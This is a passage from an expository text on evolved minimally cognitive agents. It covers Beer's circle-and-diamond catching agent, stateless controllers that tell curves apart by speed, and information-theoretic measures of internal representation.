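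Each ray feeds one sensory neuron, and each sensory neuron connects to all five interneurons, the neurons between input and output. The interneurons also connect to one another and to two motor neurons, which push the agent in opposite directions. The left half of the network mirrors the right half. Because of the feedback connections among the interneurons, this is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which every neuron obeys the equation

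τ<sub>i</sub> d*s*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*s*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ji</sub> σ(*g*<sub>j</sub>(*s*<sub>j</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub>)) + *I*<sub>i</sub>

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the state of neuron *i*, and d*s*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* is its rate of change. The connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* has strength *w*<sub>ji</sub>, which is positive if *j* excites *i* and negative if *j* inhibits it. The bias θ<sub>j</sub> sets how easily neuron *j* becomes active, and the gain *g*<sub>j</sub> sets how steeply its output rises. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) keeps every output between 0 and 1. The term *I*<sub>i</sub> is input from outside the network, which only the sensory neurons receive.

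The time constant τ<sub>i</sub> determines how slowly a neuron responds. If all of a neuron's inputs stayed constant, its state would cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its final value in a time τ<sub>i</sub>. In a falling-object trial the input keeps changing, so the neurons always lag somewhat behind it, and this lag is essential to the agent's success.

The agent's sideways speed is five times the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons, so it cannot exceed 5 units per unit of time. The coupled system has sixteen equations, one for each of the fourteen neurons and one for each of the object's two coordinates relative to the agent.

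Beer did not choose the connection strengths, biases, time constants or gain himself. He evolved them, as Nolfi did with his robots' controllers, and scored each network on 24 trials by the formula

fitness = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> / 24, where *p*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − |*d*<sub>i</sub>| for circles and *p*<sub>i</sub> = |*d*<sub>i</sub>| for diamonds

In this formula *d*<sub>i</sub> is the horizontal distance between the centres of agent and object when the object reaches the agent's level. Johnson, Philippides and Husbands later set the same task in *Active Shape Discrimination with Physical Reservoir Computers*. They capped this distance at 45 units and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a circle that lands 9 units from the agent's centre scores 0.8, and a diamond at the same distance scores 0.2. The cap prevents an agent from making up for poor catching by running very far from diamonds.

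Selection thus depended only on where the agent ended up, not on the network's internal states. Beer did not specify how the network should do the task.

Seven of Beer's fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials after 80 generations and averaged 97.08 per cent on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions. The 97.08 per cent is an average fitness score, not the share of objects the agent sorted correctly.

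The agent failed at particular starting positions. A diamond that falls exactly down the middle gives the left and right halves of the network identical input, so the agent cannot move to one side and must catch it. The agent also often missed circles from two wider bands of starting positions, which lay between the positions Beer had used during evolution.

### Centring, scanning, and catching or avoiding

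The agent first moves underneath any object, which brings the object to the centre of its field of view. It then moves back and forth beneath the object. If the object is a circle, these movements get smaller until the agent stops and catches it. If it is a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large movement to one side and stays away.

For the first half of a trial, the agent moves in much the same way for both shapes. Its movements start to differ at the second reversal of direction, when it turns back towards a circle but only pauses under a diamond before moving further away. The readings from the seven rays are also very similar early in a trial, and Beer thinks it would be quite hard to tell the shapes apart from single early snapshots. The scanning probably amplifies the small differences.

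Beer also held objects still at various heights and watched what the agent did. It centred objects that were far above it and scanned those at middle distances, moving back and forth faster under diamonds. At a height of 75 units it centred the circle and avoided the diamond, as expected. At 50 units it centred the diamond and avoided the circle. This does not normally happen, because the agent has usually centred or moved away from an object before it falls that far. The agent's ability to sort the shapes therefore depends on meeting them at the usual sequence of heights.

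### Blended shapes and categorical perception

In 1957 the psychologist Alvin Liberman and his colleagues generated a series of syllables whose opening sound changed in even steps from *b* through *d* to *g*. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* describes how listeners switched rapidly from hearing *b* to hearing *d* at one point in the series, and from *d* to *g* at a later point, instead of hearing a gradual change. This became the standard example of categorical perception, in which people or animals sort a continuous range of stimuli into classes and distinguish two stimuli from different classes better than two equally different stimuli from the same class.

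To test his agent for this, Beer needed shapes between a circle and a diamond. He described each outline by its distance from the centre in every direction, and mixed the two:

blend = (1 − α) × circle + α × diamond

When α is 0 the blend is a circle, and when α is 1 it is a diamond. The agent evolved with only these two shapes. Beer ran 1,000 trials at each value of α and found a fairly sharp boundary near 0.3. The agent caught most objects with α below that value and avoided most of those above it.

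He then compared pairs of shapes that differed by 0.1 in α and measured the difference in the agent's average catching score. This difference was greatest near the boundary, which he took as the second mark of categorical perception.

This second result adds little to the first, because both curves come from the same catching scores, and the differences between neighbouring points must be largest where one curve is steepest. Experiments on people measure discrimination with a separate task, in which listeners compare two sounds. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which includes a discrimination peak higher than labelling alone would predict and a stretching of internal distances across the boundary. *Categorical Perception* (2020) reports such stretching in trained image classifiers, where two items near the boundary produce internal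 states that are further apart than those produced by two items well inside a class. Beer did not look for this stretching in his agent, which he says he did not intend as a serious model of categorical perception.

An agent can behave as if there is a sharp boundary between two categories without having one inside it. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment in which people heard sounds between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. Even when they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach if the sound was slightly closer to "peach", so they were still sensitive to differences between sounds they put in the same category.

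With the blended shapes, the agent's tendency to catch objects fell to almost nothing beyond the boundary, then rose again to a second peak near α = 0.85, where the objects are nearly diamonds. Testing only circles and diamonds would not have revealed this peak. Beer was not surprised that the evolved agent made mistakes on shapes it had never encountered, but the peak proved to be an important clue to the mechanism.

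### What the agent responds to, and when it decides

A circle 30 units across fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two objects differ only in the diamond's four corners. The agent can see three of these from below. Beer made objects with all eight combinations of the three corners and found that a single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid an object. The corner pointing towards the agent made very little difference.

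A corner at the side makes an object wider, so the agent might be responding to width rather than corners. Beer tested this with horizontal lines, wedges, ellipses, diamonds and blends of various widths. For every type, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about the same width (mean 33.1 units, standard deviation 0.6). The unexpected second peak also recurred, at about 40.3 units. The exact boundary varied consistently with the type of object, which suggests the agent is also slightly sensitive to how far an object protrudes towards it.

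The agent therefore does tell circles from diamonds when it meets the two objects it evolved with, but that description is misleading about the property it responds to. A line without any curve or corner can make it behave as if it had met a circle. The capuchin monkeys that mistook a slice of watermelon for a person present the same problem, but with the agent, Beer could go on to find out how the cue produces the behaviour.

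Beer first tried to find out when the agent decides whether to catch or avoid an object, by replacing a circle with a diamond during the fall, or a diamond with a circle. The outcome changed sharply several times as he moved the switch later. If the agent had decided at a single moment, the outcome would have changed only once, because switches before that moment would affect it and later ones would not. With a circle, the agent was uncommitted while it centred the object, then largely committed to catching it during the first scan. In later scans it was uncommitted again, except around each reversal of direction. It became permanently committed only near the last reversal, when the catch was almost complete. With a diamond, it was fairly committed to avoidance by the time of the pause, but this commitment also wavered during the final scan.

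Beer concludes that it makes little sense to say that the agent has decided before it has acted. The agent has no moment of decision that it then carries out.

### Movement fields and slow neurons

An object's position affects how the agent moves, and the agent's movement affects where the object appears in its field of view. To explain the behaviour, Beer separated these two effects. He calculated how fast and in which direction the agent would move if an object were held at one position until the network settled. He repeated this for every position to make a map for each shape, which he called a steady-state velocity field.

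The maps contain three main kinds of region. In a centring region, the network would settle into movement that brings the object towards the midline of the agent's view. In an avoidance region, it would settle into movement that takes the object away from the midline. In the third kind, it would settle into no movement. An important region of this third kind lies on the midline and can be called the still region. In a few places, the network could settle in more than one way, depending on its state when the object arrived.

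The real object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the network never has time to settle. Its output is always moving toward the response that suits the object's current position, but still partly reflects the response that suited an earlier one. Beer compares this lag to inertia.

When a circle appears on the left of the agent's view, it is in a centring region, and the agent moves to bring it towards the midline. Because the neurons respond slowly, the agent is still moving when the circle reaches the midline, and it overshoots. The circle is now in a centring region on the other side, which gradually reverses the agent's direction, and the agent overshoots again. These repeated overshoots are the scans, and the network has no separate scanning routine. If the interneurons respond faster, less inertia builds up and the agent's performance drops sharply.

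On its last approach to the midline, the circle enters the still region. By then the agent has little inertia left. The network settles, the agent almost stops moving, and the circle stays near the midline until it lands.

A diamond at first moves through the agent's view much as a circle does, but its avoidance regions are much larger and begin higher up, so it enters one at the second reversal. The agent pauses there, whereas it would have turned back towards a circle. A centring region then moves the diamond part of the way back towards the midline, but the large avoidance region pushes it out again, and it lands well to the side.

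The regions are larger for diamonds because of simple geometry. Their borders lie where a ray starts or stops touching the object, and a wide object touches the outer rays while it is still high up. For a diamond of width *w*, the top of the still region is at height

*y* = *m* × *w*/2

where *m* is the slope of one of the rays. A full-sized diamond is about 41 per cent wider than one shrunk to the width of a circle, so its still region begins about 41 per cent higher. In this way width affects the agent's movement at every stage of the fall, without the network first having to measure it.

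The same geometry explains the second peak. The paths of objects that start on the left and on the right form two bundles, which cross at the midline several times. Circles reach the still region at the fourth crossing, where the bundles merge. As objects get wider, the still region moves up. At α of about 0.8 to 0.85 it meets the bundles at their third crossing instead, and the agent stops under an object very like a diamond.

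Beer realised that even wider objects should stop the agent at the second crossing and then at the first, so he predicted two more peaks. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both, one at widths from about 47.7 to 54.5 units and the other rising slowly from about 59. Both began close to the widths he had calculated from the equation for the still region. This counts against the idea that the agent measures width and compares it with a limit, because such an agent would not be expected to avoid an object 45 units wide and catch one 52 units wide.

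Internal state also matters at the end of the process, because an object can enter the still region without the agent stopping. Beer compared a normal catch with a trial in which the agent wrongly avoided a circle. Both circles entered the still region, where the network was heading towards zero movement. In the avoidance trial, the neurons were in a different state on entry and produced a larger sideways movement, which carried the circle out before the network could settle. The earlier results with switched shapes have a similar explanation. A switch replaces one map with the other but leaves the state of the neurons unchanged, so its effect depends on where the object is and on what the neurons have been doing.

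### Cutting one connection

Beer next looked for the neurons responsible. The central interneuron does little because it is off most of the time. Removing it barely affected the avoidance of diamonds, though the score for circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent. The other four interneurons form two mirrored pairs. In one pair, each neuron responds mainly to objects on its own side, and in the other, each responds mainly to objects on the opposite side.

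The still region arises because inhibition outweighs excitation in all four neurons when an object covers the middle five rays or all seven. A near, central object silences the interneurons that would move the agent, so the agent stops. Objects of many shapes can have this effect, and a wide object has it from higher up.

To find out why the last scan ends early under a circle, Beer concentrated on interneuron 9, which drives the scans from left to right. In earlier scans, it stays active until the object reaches the right half of the view, where signals from three sensory neurons inhibit it. In the last scan, interneuron 12 becomes active as the circle nears the midline. It stops the movement by inhibiting interneuron 9 and by acting on the motor neurons in the opposite way to interneuron 9.

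If this account is correct, briefly cutting the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 just as the circle enters the still region should make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle. When Beer made this cut in simulation, interneuron 9 stayed active for about as long as in the earlier scans, and the agent overshot the circle and moved away much as it does from a diamond, though one scan later.

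Beer predicted where and when to intervene and what the effect would be, which is good evidence that he had identified how the agent stops. It does not show that interneuron 12 stands for a circle. Beer argues that when damage to one element causes a particular mistake, the most we can conclude is that the element has a role in the dynamics, meaning the way the system changes over time.

### Where Beer locates the distinction

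Beer found no evidence of circle or corner detectors in the network. The agent's behaviour is sensitive to width, but he found no evidence that any combination of interneuron activity represents width. He also found no straightforward neural counterpart to the agent's decision. The interneurons are active at several times in trials with both shapes. In his view, any meaning their activity has lies in how it affects the agent's behaviour and how sensitive the agent is to later sensory input.

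He therefore locates the distinction between circles and diamonds in the coupled system of brain, body and environment. He writes that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The difference emerges as the object falls and the agent moves beneath it. His best support for this is the experiment with stationary objects, in which the same network treats circles as diamonds and diamonds as circles when they are shown at a height of 50 units.

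Beer does not claim to have disproved that agents have representations, because he thinks the word is too flexible for any single case to disprove it. He also partly accepts the criticism that this task is not representation-hungry, meaning that the agent has little need for an internal stand-in because the object is nearly always in view. The journal published commentaries on the paper, and Marco Mirolli later re-examined the question with similar agents.

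Beer's negative findings are not equally strong. The tests with corners and widths, together with the activity of the neurons, make a corner detector very unlikely. The claim about width is harder to establish, because width could be encoded across several neurons in a way that examining them one at a time would miss. Beer did not train a probe to read width from the interneurons' combined activity, and even a successful probe would not have settled whether the agent used that information, as the robot driven by living neurons showed.

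### Fitzpatrick's agents

Paul Fitzpatrick, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evolved agents for a course paper before Beer's full analysis was available. He used the same kind of network and falling shapes as Beer, and ran the algorithm for several thousand generations. Every agent he evolved on Beer's original task relied on width in some way. The one he analysed in detail treated a circle 42.4 units across as a diamond, and a diamond 30 units across as a circle.

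Unlike Beer's agent, this agent had something like a time of decision. When Fitzpatrick switched the shape early in a trial, the agent responded to the new shape. If he switched it after a certain point, the agent kept responding to the old shape, even with the new one in full view. An agent can therefore solve the task without the repeated wavering seen in Beer's agent.

Fitzpatrick then gave one sensor at a time the input it would receive from the opposite shape to the one the other six were detecting, an experiment that would be very hard to do on an animal. Only two of the seven sensors had much effect on the agent's choice. Their responses overlapped in time as the agent moved under a diamond but were separated by a gap under a circle. By artificially changing the length of this gap, he could shift the agent's behaviour from attraction to repulsion. When he reduced the sensors' output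 to on or off, the agent still chose correctly and was only slightly less efficient at catching.

This agent thus gets information about width from the time between two signals, which depends on its own movement. Neither sensor responds during that gap, so something has to preserve the effect of the first signal until the second arrives. The activity of the interneurons could do this, and so could the agent's changing position.

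Fitzpatrick looked for an interneuron that represented the object's width, but the activity of all five correlated with it. He points out that this is unsurprising, since every sensory neuron feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. The most striking differences in activity between circles and diamonds came late in the trial, when they resulted from how close the agent was to the object.

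He therefore gave the interneurons small "kicks", one neuron at a time and at different moments. Kicks to three of the five had little effect at any time. Kicks to the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only during a limited period, which matched the period when the agent was sensitive to a change of shape. So although all five neurons carried information about width, the outcome was sensitive to disturbances in only two.

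Fitzpatrick grants that the state of these two neurons has some features of a representation, because it correlates with something outside the agent and affects what the agent does. He still prefers to call it a bifurcation, a point at which a small difference sends a system down one of two paths. A little earlier or later, the state of the same neurons means something else, if it means anything. The critical period shifts with the distance to the object, and if the object starts on the other side of the agent, a different pair of neurons plays this role.

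The last of these reasons is weak. In a network whose halves mirror each other, neurons on the left and right must exchange roles when the object changes sides, whether or not they represent anything. A state can also represent something briefly. More seriously, a kick is a crude intervention. Near a point where the system could go either way, almost any push may change the outcome, even if it carries no information about the object. A better test would give the two neurons the activity they normally have with an object of a different width, and check whether the agent then behaves as it does with that object.

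Fitzpatrick mentions in a footnote that one of his other agents had a neuron with high activity for diamonds and low activity for circles. He did not think this alone would show that the agent used a representation, since one would still have to find the part of the agent that uses it. But the neuron is a reason not to generalise from Beer's agent, because evolution can solve the same task with or without a neuron that looks like a diamond detector.

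### Other networks and other tasks

Beer says that nobody had yet compared a large set of successful networks for this task, as he and his colleagues had done for simulated walking. Later experiments partly address this gap.

Johnson and colleagues kept the sensory neurons but replaced the other seven with two mirrored networks of masses joined by springs. Signals from the sensors pushed on the masses. The motors responded to a weighted sum of how far the springs were stretched and, in most versions, how fast they were moving. Five of the first 20 evolutionary runs produced agents that scored about 98 per cent or better. One of these agents crept towards objects in small steps, and another found them quickly and then swung from side to side before committing itself. An agent from a later set of runs scanned back and forth. A stretched spring keeps moving after the push on it has changed,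 so it can provide the kind of lag Beer found in his neurons.

The balance between movement and internal processing can vary too. In *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Beer describes work with Paul Williams on agents that met two falling objects in turn and had to catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. Some evolved strategies depended strongly on the body, while others were largely disembodied.

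Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, used Beer's agent design but asked the agent to catch circles and avoid lines. The lines were as long as the circles were wide, so the agent could not tell them apart by width alone. Two interneurons were enough to score 98.5 per cent. The researchers then evolved agents that also had to balance a pole, with no signal for which task they were doing. The best agent with two interneurons scored over 95 per cent on both tasks.

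The activity of this agent's interneurons and motor neurons was almost identical during one phase of catching a circle and one phase of balancing the pole. Yet the agent was keeping the circle near its first ray in one case and swinging the pole around its third ray in the other. Its behaviour differed because of what it had done beforehand and what was in front of it. Someone who recorded only these neurons during that phase could not have told which task the agent was doing, so their activity then cannot have stood specifically for a circle. If it stood for anything, it must have been something the two tasks share, such as which way to move next.

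## Can an agent categorise objects with no internal state at all?

Beer's agent depends on neurons that respond slowly, so it has internal states, though none seems to stand for a circle or a diamond. Other agents sort objects without internal states. Mirolli (2012) reports in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* that such agents can do well even at Beer's kind of task. Woolford and Egbert (2022) evolved stateless agents for a simpler task, where the mechanism is easy to work out by hand.

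### Two curves and one sensor

The agent slides left and right above two bell-shaped curves of equal height, one narrow and one wide. Its only sensor measures the distance to the point directly below it. In one version of the task, the agent has to stop at the peak of the narrow curve, and in the other at the peak of the wide one. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) introduced the task in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* and compared it to a blind person exploring shapes with a cane.

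The sensor reading equals the height of the curve below the agent:

*s* = e<sup>−*x*²/2σ²</sup>

Here *x* is the agent's distance from the peak, and σ, which sets the width of the curve, is 0.03 for the narrow curve and 0.08 for the wide one. The arena is one unit across, and an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. A single reading cannot identify the curve. For example, a reading of 0.5 occurs on both sides of both peaks, so it fits four positions.

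The controller receives this reading and a motor value *m*, which sets the agent's velocity. At 0.5 the agent stands still, and at 0 or 1 it moves at full speed in one direction or the other. The controller's output is the rate at which the motor value changes:

d*m*/d*t* = *f*(*s*, *m*)

The function *f* stays the same throughout the agent's life and has no other inputs. Woolford and Egbert place this design between Braitenberg's carts, which respond to their sensors alone, and recurrent networks, whose internal neurons also affect the response.

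Woolford and Egbert built *f* from eleven nodes. Each node corresponds to a combination of reading and motor value, and pushes the motor value up or down when the agent is near that combination. They evolved 57 numbers, five for each node and two for the function as a whole, over 220 generations with a population of 100. They tested each controller in 108 trials of 40 simulated seconds and scored it by the agent's average distance from the correct peak during the last eight seconds. In the final 20 generations, they also multiplied this distance by the agent's velocity, which favoured agents that came to a stop.

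### How the same reading leads to different actions

A rule much simpler than the evolved functions shows how this can work. Suppose the agent moves right at 0.2 units per second whenever the reading is below 0.5. When the reading is 0.5 or more, it slows by 0.212 units per second each second until it stops. This rule uses only the current reading and velocity.

The reading reaches 0.5 when the agent is 1.177σ from the peak. The curve's slope there is 0.589/σ, so the same small movement changes the reading much more on the narrow curve.

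| | Narrow curve (σ = 0.03) | Wide curve (σ = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the peak at a reading of 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| Slope at that point | 19.6 | 7.4 |
| Reading after moving 0.01 closer | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Speed at the peak | 0.16 | 0 |
| Result | Leaves the curve at a speed of 0.10 | Stops at the peak |

The agent arrives at both curves with the same sensor reading and speed, and it brakes equally hard on both. The wide curve keeps the reading above 0.5 over a longer distance, so the agent has time to stop. It is still moving at the narrow peak but has stopped at the wide one. Its speed therefore distinguishes the curves, even though the sensor reading is exactly 1 at both peaks.

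The rule also creates a category boundary at a σ of about 0.04. The agent stops somewhere on any wider curve and passes over any narrower one. Yet none of the rule's three numbers (0.5, 0.2 and 0.212) is a width, and the boundary would move if the agent approached faster or braked harder.

An evolved function can also use the different readings that follow the same movement. For instance, if it slows the agent more at a reading of 0.57 than at 0.70, the agent's speeds on the two curves diverge sooner.

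The agents that Woolford and Egbert evolved to stop on the wide curve brake roughly this way. Those evolved to stop on the narrow curve speed up first. On the wide curve they speed up for longer and are then going too fast to enter the range of readings and speeds in which they would brake. On the narrow curve they gain only a little speed, slow down as they pass the peak, turn back and stop.

Both strategies require the agent to reach the critical reading at about the same speed each time. From most starting positions, the evolved agents quickly settle into a standard approach from one side. If they come to a curve from the other side, they turn back before the peak. But an agent will stop over the wrong curve if it starts a trial there with a reading and speed it would normally have only over the right one.

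### Success rates and category boundaries

Evolution produced an effective controller in all ten runs of each version. The agents that had to stop on the wide curve consistently scored better.

Woolford and Egbert then tested the agents on curves of other widths, with 900 starting conditions for each pair of curves. One agent, which had evolved to stop on the narrow curve, treated curves with σ up to about 0.051 as narrow and those above about 0.06 as wide. For an agent that had evolved to stop on the wide curve, the limits were about 0.045 and 0.056. Between an agent's two limits, its behaviour depended heavily on its starting position and speed. The limits varied from agent to agent, though all had evolved with the same two widths. Like Beer's tests, these tests measured sorting, not discrimination.

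For comparison, Woolford and Egbert evolved continuous-time recurrent neural networks with two neurons. They doubled the population and the number of generations because good networks were harder to find. The networks learned to stop on the wide curve about as well as the stateless agents did, also by braking from one side. They left almost no gap between narrow and wide. In ten runs, none learned to stop on the narrow curve.

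This failure does not show that internal state is a handicap. A two-neuron network has far fewer adjustable parameters than a function with eleven nodes, and Woolford and Egbert say the network would need more neurons to produce equally complex behaviour. Buhrmann's team had also evolved a network with the same layout that did stop on the narrow curve. Its input was the sensor reading's rate of change, which depends directly on how steep the curve is.

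The comparison does show that success at this task is weak evidence that an agent has an internal category. When reading and velocity are the same, nothing in the stateless controller differs between a wide curve and a narrow one. Evolution has built the category into *f*, in the sense that another function would put the boundary elsewhere. But *f* is the same whichever curve the agent is over, so it cannot indicate that a particular curve is wide.

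### Using position instead of memory

An agent's position can play a similar role to its speed. Nolfi's robots can leave walls but stay beside cylinders using only six front sensors connected directly to two motors. In *Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, Nolfi reduces their responses to four rules: drive forward if nothing is near, turn left if the right sensors respond, turn right if the left sensors respond, and back away if the front sensors respond.

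Nolfi explains in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* that the same turn has different results beside the two objects. When the robot turns left beside a cylinder, the new readings trigger a right turn, which leads to another left turn, and this alternation keeps the robot in place. Beside a wall, the readings after a left turn trigger another left turn, and the robot keeps turning until it can drive away. The four rules alone do not guarantee this result, because small differences in how sharply the robot turns add up and can prevent it from staying by the cylinder.

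Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, describes this as one of several ways movement can make up for a lack of internal state. An agent can move to where its readings are less ambiguous. It can also gain from always behaving in a certain way, because a reading can then carry information that it would not carry if the agent moved at random. In the example with the curves, a reading of 1 at zero speed indicates the wide curve only because the agent always approaches at 0.2.

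In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) tested a stateless controller on two tasks that seem to require memory. The agent had to tell objects apart and, in a separate task, orient itself by vision even when its sensory input was inverted. It succeeded at the second task without any record of whether its input was inverted, which an observer would expect it to need because the correct response to the same signal depends on this. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo attribute the agent's success to its immediate responses together with its recent history of interaction with the environment, and conclude that nobody could deduce such behaviour from the controller alone.

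Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, compared agents with and without internal memory on a categorisation task in which identical sensor readings called for different responses. Both kinds of agent could do the task. Those with internal memory used it, while those without used the environment as an external memory and could even organise their behaviour around stimuli that were no longer present.

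*Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*, by Buckley, Fine and colleagues, describes experiments in which an agent with one light sensor had to approach a series of lights. From time to time the sensor moved between the front and back of the agent's body, without any signal to the agent. In 70 evolutionary runs, no stateless network got beyond the first stage, in which the sensor was always at the front. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the full task is difficult or perhaps impossible for a stateless controller with that body and environment.

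The task was also hard for recurrent networks, which succeeded in only three of 50 runs. But if stateless networks had the same chance of success, the probability of 70 failures in a row would be only about 1 per cent. The stateless networks probably did worse because each new light appeared at a random place, so the agent's position relative to it held no record of where the sensor was. These networks also received no information about their own speed.

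Nolfi argues that many agents fall between the purely stateless and the purely representational. One example is a robot that drove laps of a small maze and had to signal when it returned to a place where it had earlier found a black disc. It had two slow internal neurons that kept traces of what it had recently sensed, because their states drifted towards different values depending on the input. The robot met the same corridors in the same order and at the same pace on every lap, so the neurons were in a different state at each place and their states indicated its location.

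### Does the body count as part of the agent?

Someone who believes that categorising requires internal state can reply that these agents have it in their bodies. The sensor reading is the same at the peaks of the two curves, but the speed is different. Speed is an internal state if the agent includes its body, and one of the agent's inputs if the agent is only the controller.

This reply is strong against Woolford and Egbert's agent. Its controller outputs changes in the motor value, which add up over time, so the motor value depends partly on earlier readings. The accumulating neuron in Vasas and Chittka's model of counting bees works in much the same way, and everyone would call that neuron's activity an internal state. In the two-neuron networks, the second neuron's state sets the velocity and counts as internal. Part of the difference between the stateless agents and the networks therefore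 comes from what the researchers chose to call the controller.

Buhrmann and colleagues accept that, for their purposes, the division of variables between agent and environment is conventional, but insist that researchers keep to it once they have chosen it. A soft body makes the choice harder. In *Active Shape Discrimination with Compliant Bodies as Reservoir Computers*, Johnson, Philippides and Husbands describe the body as the main site of computation in their spring-based agents for Beer's task. The controller has many internal states if the springs are counted as part of it, but may have hardly any if they are counted as part of the body.

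Position is a weaker candidate for an internal state than speed. A robot's distance from a cylinder is a relation between the two, and an experimenter can change it by moving the cylinder without touching the robot.

The boundary determines whether it is right to say that the agent has no memory, but not what would happen in an experiment. Suppose someone stops the agent from the worked example by hand on the peak of the narrow curve. Its reading is now 1 and its speed is 0, just as on the peak of the wide curve. Because the agent is not moving, its reading will not change, so it will stay on the wrong curve. This prediction follows from the rule whether we call speed a state of the agent or an input to its controller.

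The agent's speed is also not a general record of width, even when the body is included. In the example, the agent leaves the narrow curve at a speed of 0.10 and then returns to 0.2, so it passes through 0.16 again, possibly with no curve beneath it. A speed of 0.16 indicates a narrow curve only when the reading is 1, and the agent loses that information as it moves on. Woolford and Egbert add that even this use of speed may depend on the simulated body, because a legged animal or robot has a different relation between movement and sensing and might not be able to use its motor state in the same way.

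## When does a task force an agent to carry information inside?

Woolford and Egbert's agent tells two curves apart by its speed, and Nolfi's robots stay beside cylinders because of where their own turns take them. In both cases, the agent can sense the object while acting. It is harder to see how an agent could respond to something it can no longer sense, or never could, without some internal state.

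Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems representation-hungry in "Doing without Representing?" (1994). They described two kinds. One kind involves things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible, as when someone plans a holiday. The other requires a response to a property whose instances have little in common physically. A stamp, a ring and a painting may all be valuable, but no simple sensor could pick out valuable things.

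John Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera" (1991) gave a criterion for the kind of representation that such problems seem to require. A plant that turns its leaves towards the sun does not need to represent the sun, because the sunlight can guide the leaves. If the thing that matters is not always available to guide behaviour, something else can stand in for it, and Haugeland called that stand-in a representation. A plant that kept turning at the right rate through an hour of thick cloud would be a candidate for having one. Its stand-in could also be wrong, for instance if someone rotated the pot, whereas a plant guided directly by the light has no stand-in to be wrong. Haugeland also required the stand-in to belong to a wider scheme in which other states would stand in for other things.

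### When present input is not enough

Suppose two histories leave an agent with the same sensor readings but call for different actions. A stateless controller will act the same way after both, so it must be wrong after one of them. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes this problem in agents that sense only part of their world, where the same cue can require different behaviour depending on recent events.

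A closed-loop agent may still not need to carry the information inside, because it can behave so that the two histories never lead to the same readings. A task forces the agent to carry information inside only if the conflict remains however the agent moves.

In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents for a task that comes close to this. The agent receives one of two smells and must open its mouth for edible food and keep it shut for inedible food. The experimenters occasionally swap which smell goes with which food, and the agent can detect the swap only from the reward or punishment that follows its response. Opening its mouth does not change where it is or what it will smell next, so it cannot keep a record of the current rule in its surroundings. The simplest successful agents had three interconnected neurons. The neurons' joint state fell into separate regions depending on recent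 events, and the same smell led to different responses from different regions.

### Mirolli's two experiments

Mirolli used Beer's method of building minimally cognitive agents and looking inside them, but counted an internal state as a representation only if it stood in for something in the world. In his first experiment, on a simple categorisation task, he found no such state. However, agents with no internal states also performed well, and Mirolli recognised that this undermined the relevance of the task. If an agent can manage without internal states, it is no surprise that the ones it has do not represent anything.

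He then made the task more representation-hungry with a simple change. In the agents evolved on the new version, internal states did qualify as representations.

The first result shows that a network can have feedback connections and still fail the test. The second shows that agents of the kind Beer studied can have representations, so their absence from Beer's agent may have more to do with the circles-and-diamonds task than with embodied agents in general. Mirolli's experiment only had to show that representations can occur. The objection that he altered the task until he got a positive result would be fair against a claim about how common they are. The experiment leaves open whether the new task forced the agents to have representations, since agents may evolve to use an internal state even where something else would have worked.

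### Measuring what internal states add to the sensors

Standing in can also be a matter of degree. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure it with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable *X* is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

If a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, its direction has an entropy of one bit. Information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

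Let *E* be the state of the environment, *S* the state of the sensors and *M* the agent's internal state. The measure *R* is the information that *M* carries about *E* beyond what *S* already provides:

*R* = *I*(*E*; *M* | *S*) = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the environment given the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty given both the sensor readings and the internal state.

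Marstaller and colleagues subtract what the sensors provide to exclude devices such as a digital camera. The camera's internal state matches the scene in great detail, but the sensor chip completely determines that state, so the camera's *R* is zero.

For example, a block crosses an agent's view, moving left or right with equal probability, and then disappears. The agent must later act according to the direction the block was moving.

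| Agent | Uncertainty given the sensors | Uncertainty given the sensors and internal state | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its sensor, block in view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies its sensor, block gone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps the direction in a memory cell, block gone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves to the side the block went, block gone; position counts as internal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same agent; position counts as part of the environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

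The last two rows describe the same agent doing the same thing, so we cannot use *R* to decide where an agent ends. If the agent could also sense its position, for instance by touching a wall, its sensors would provide the direction and *R* would be 0 wherever we drew the boundary.

Marstaller and colleagues do draw a boundary, and they include the network's motor outputs in *M*. By that rule, even the stateless agent in the two-curve worked example scores one bit at a peak if the curves are equally likely, because its speed there differs between the curves while its sensor reading is the same.

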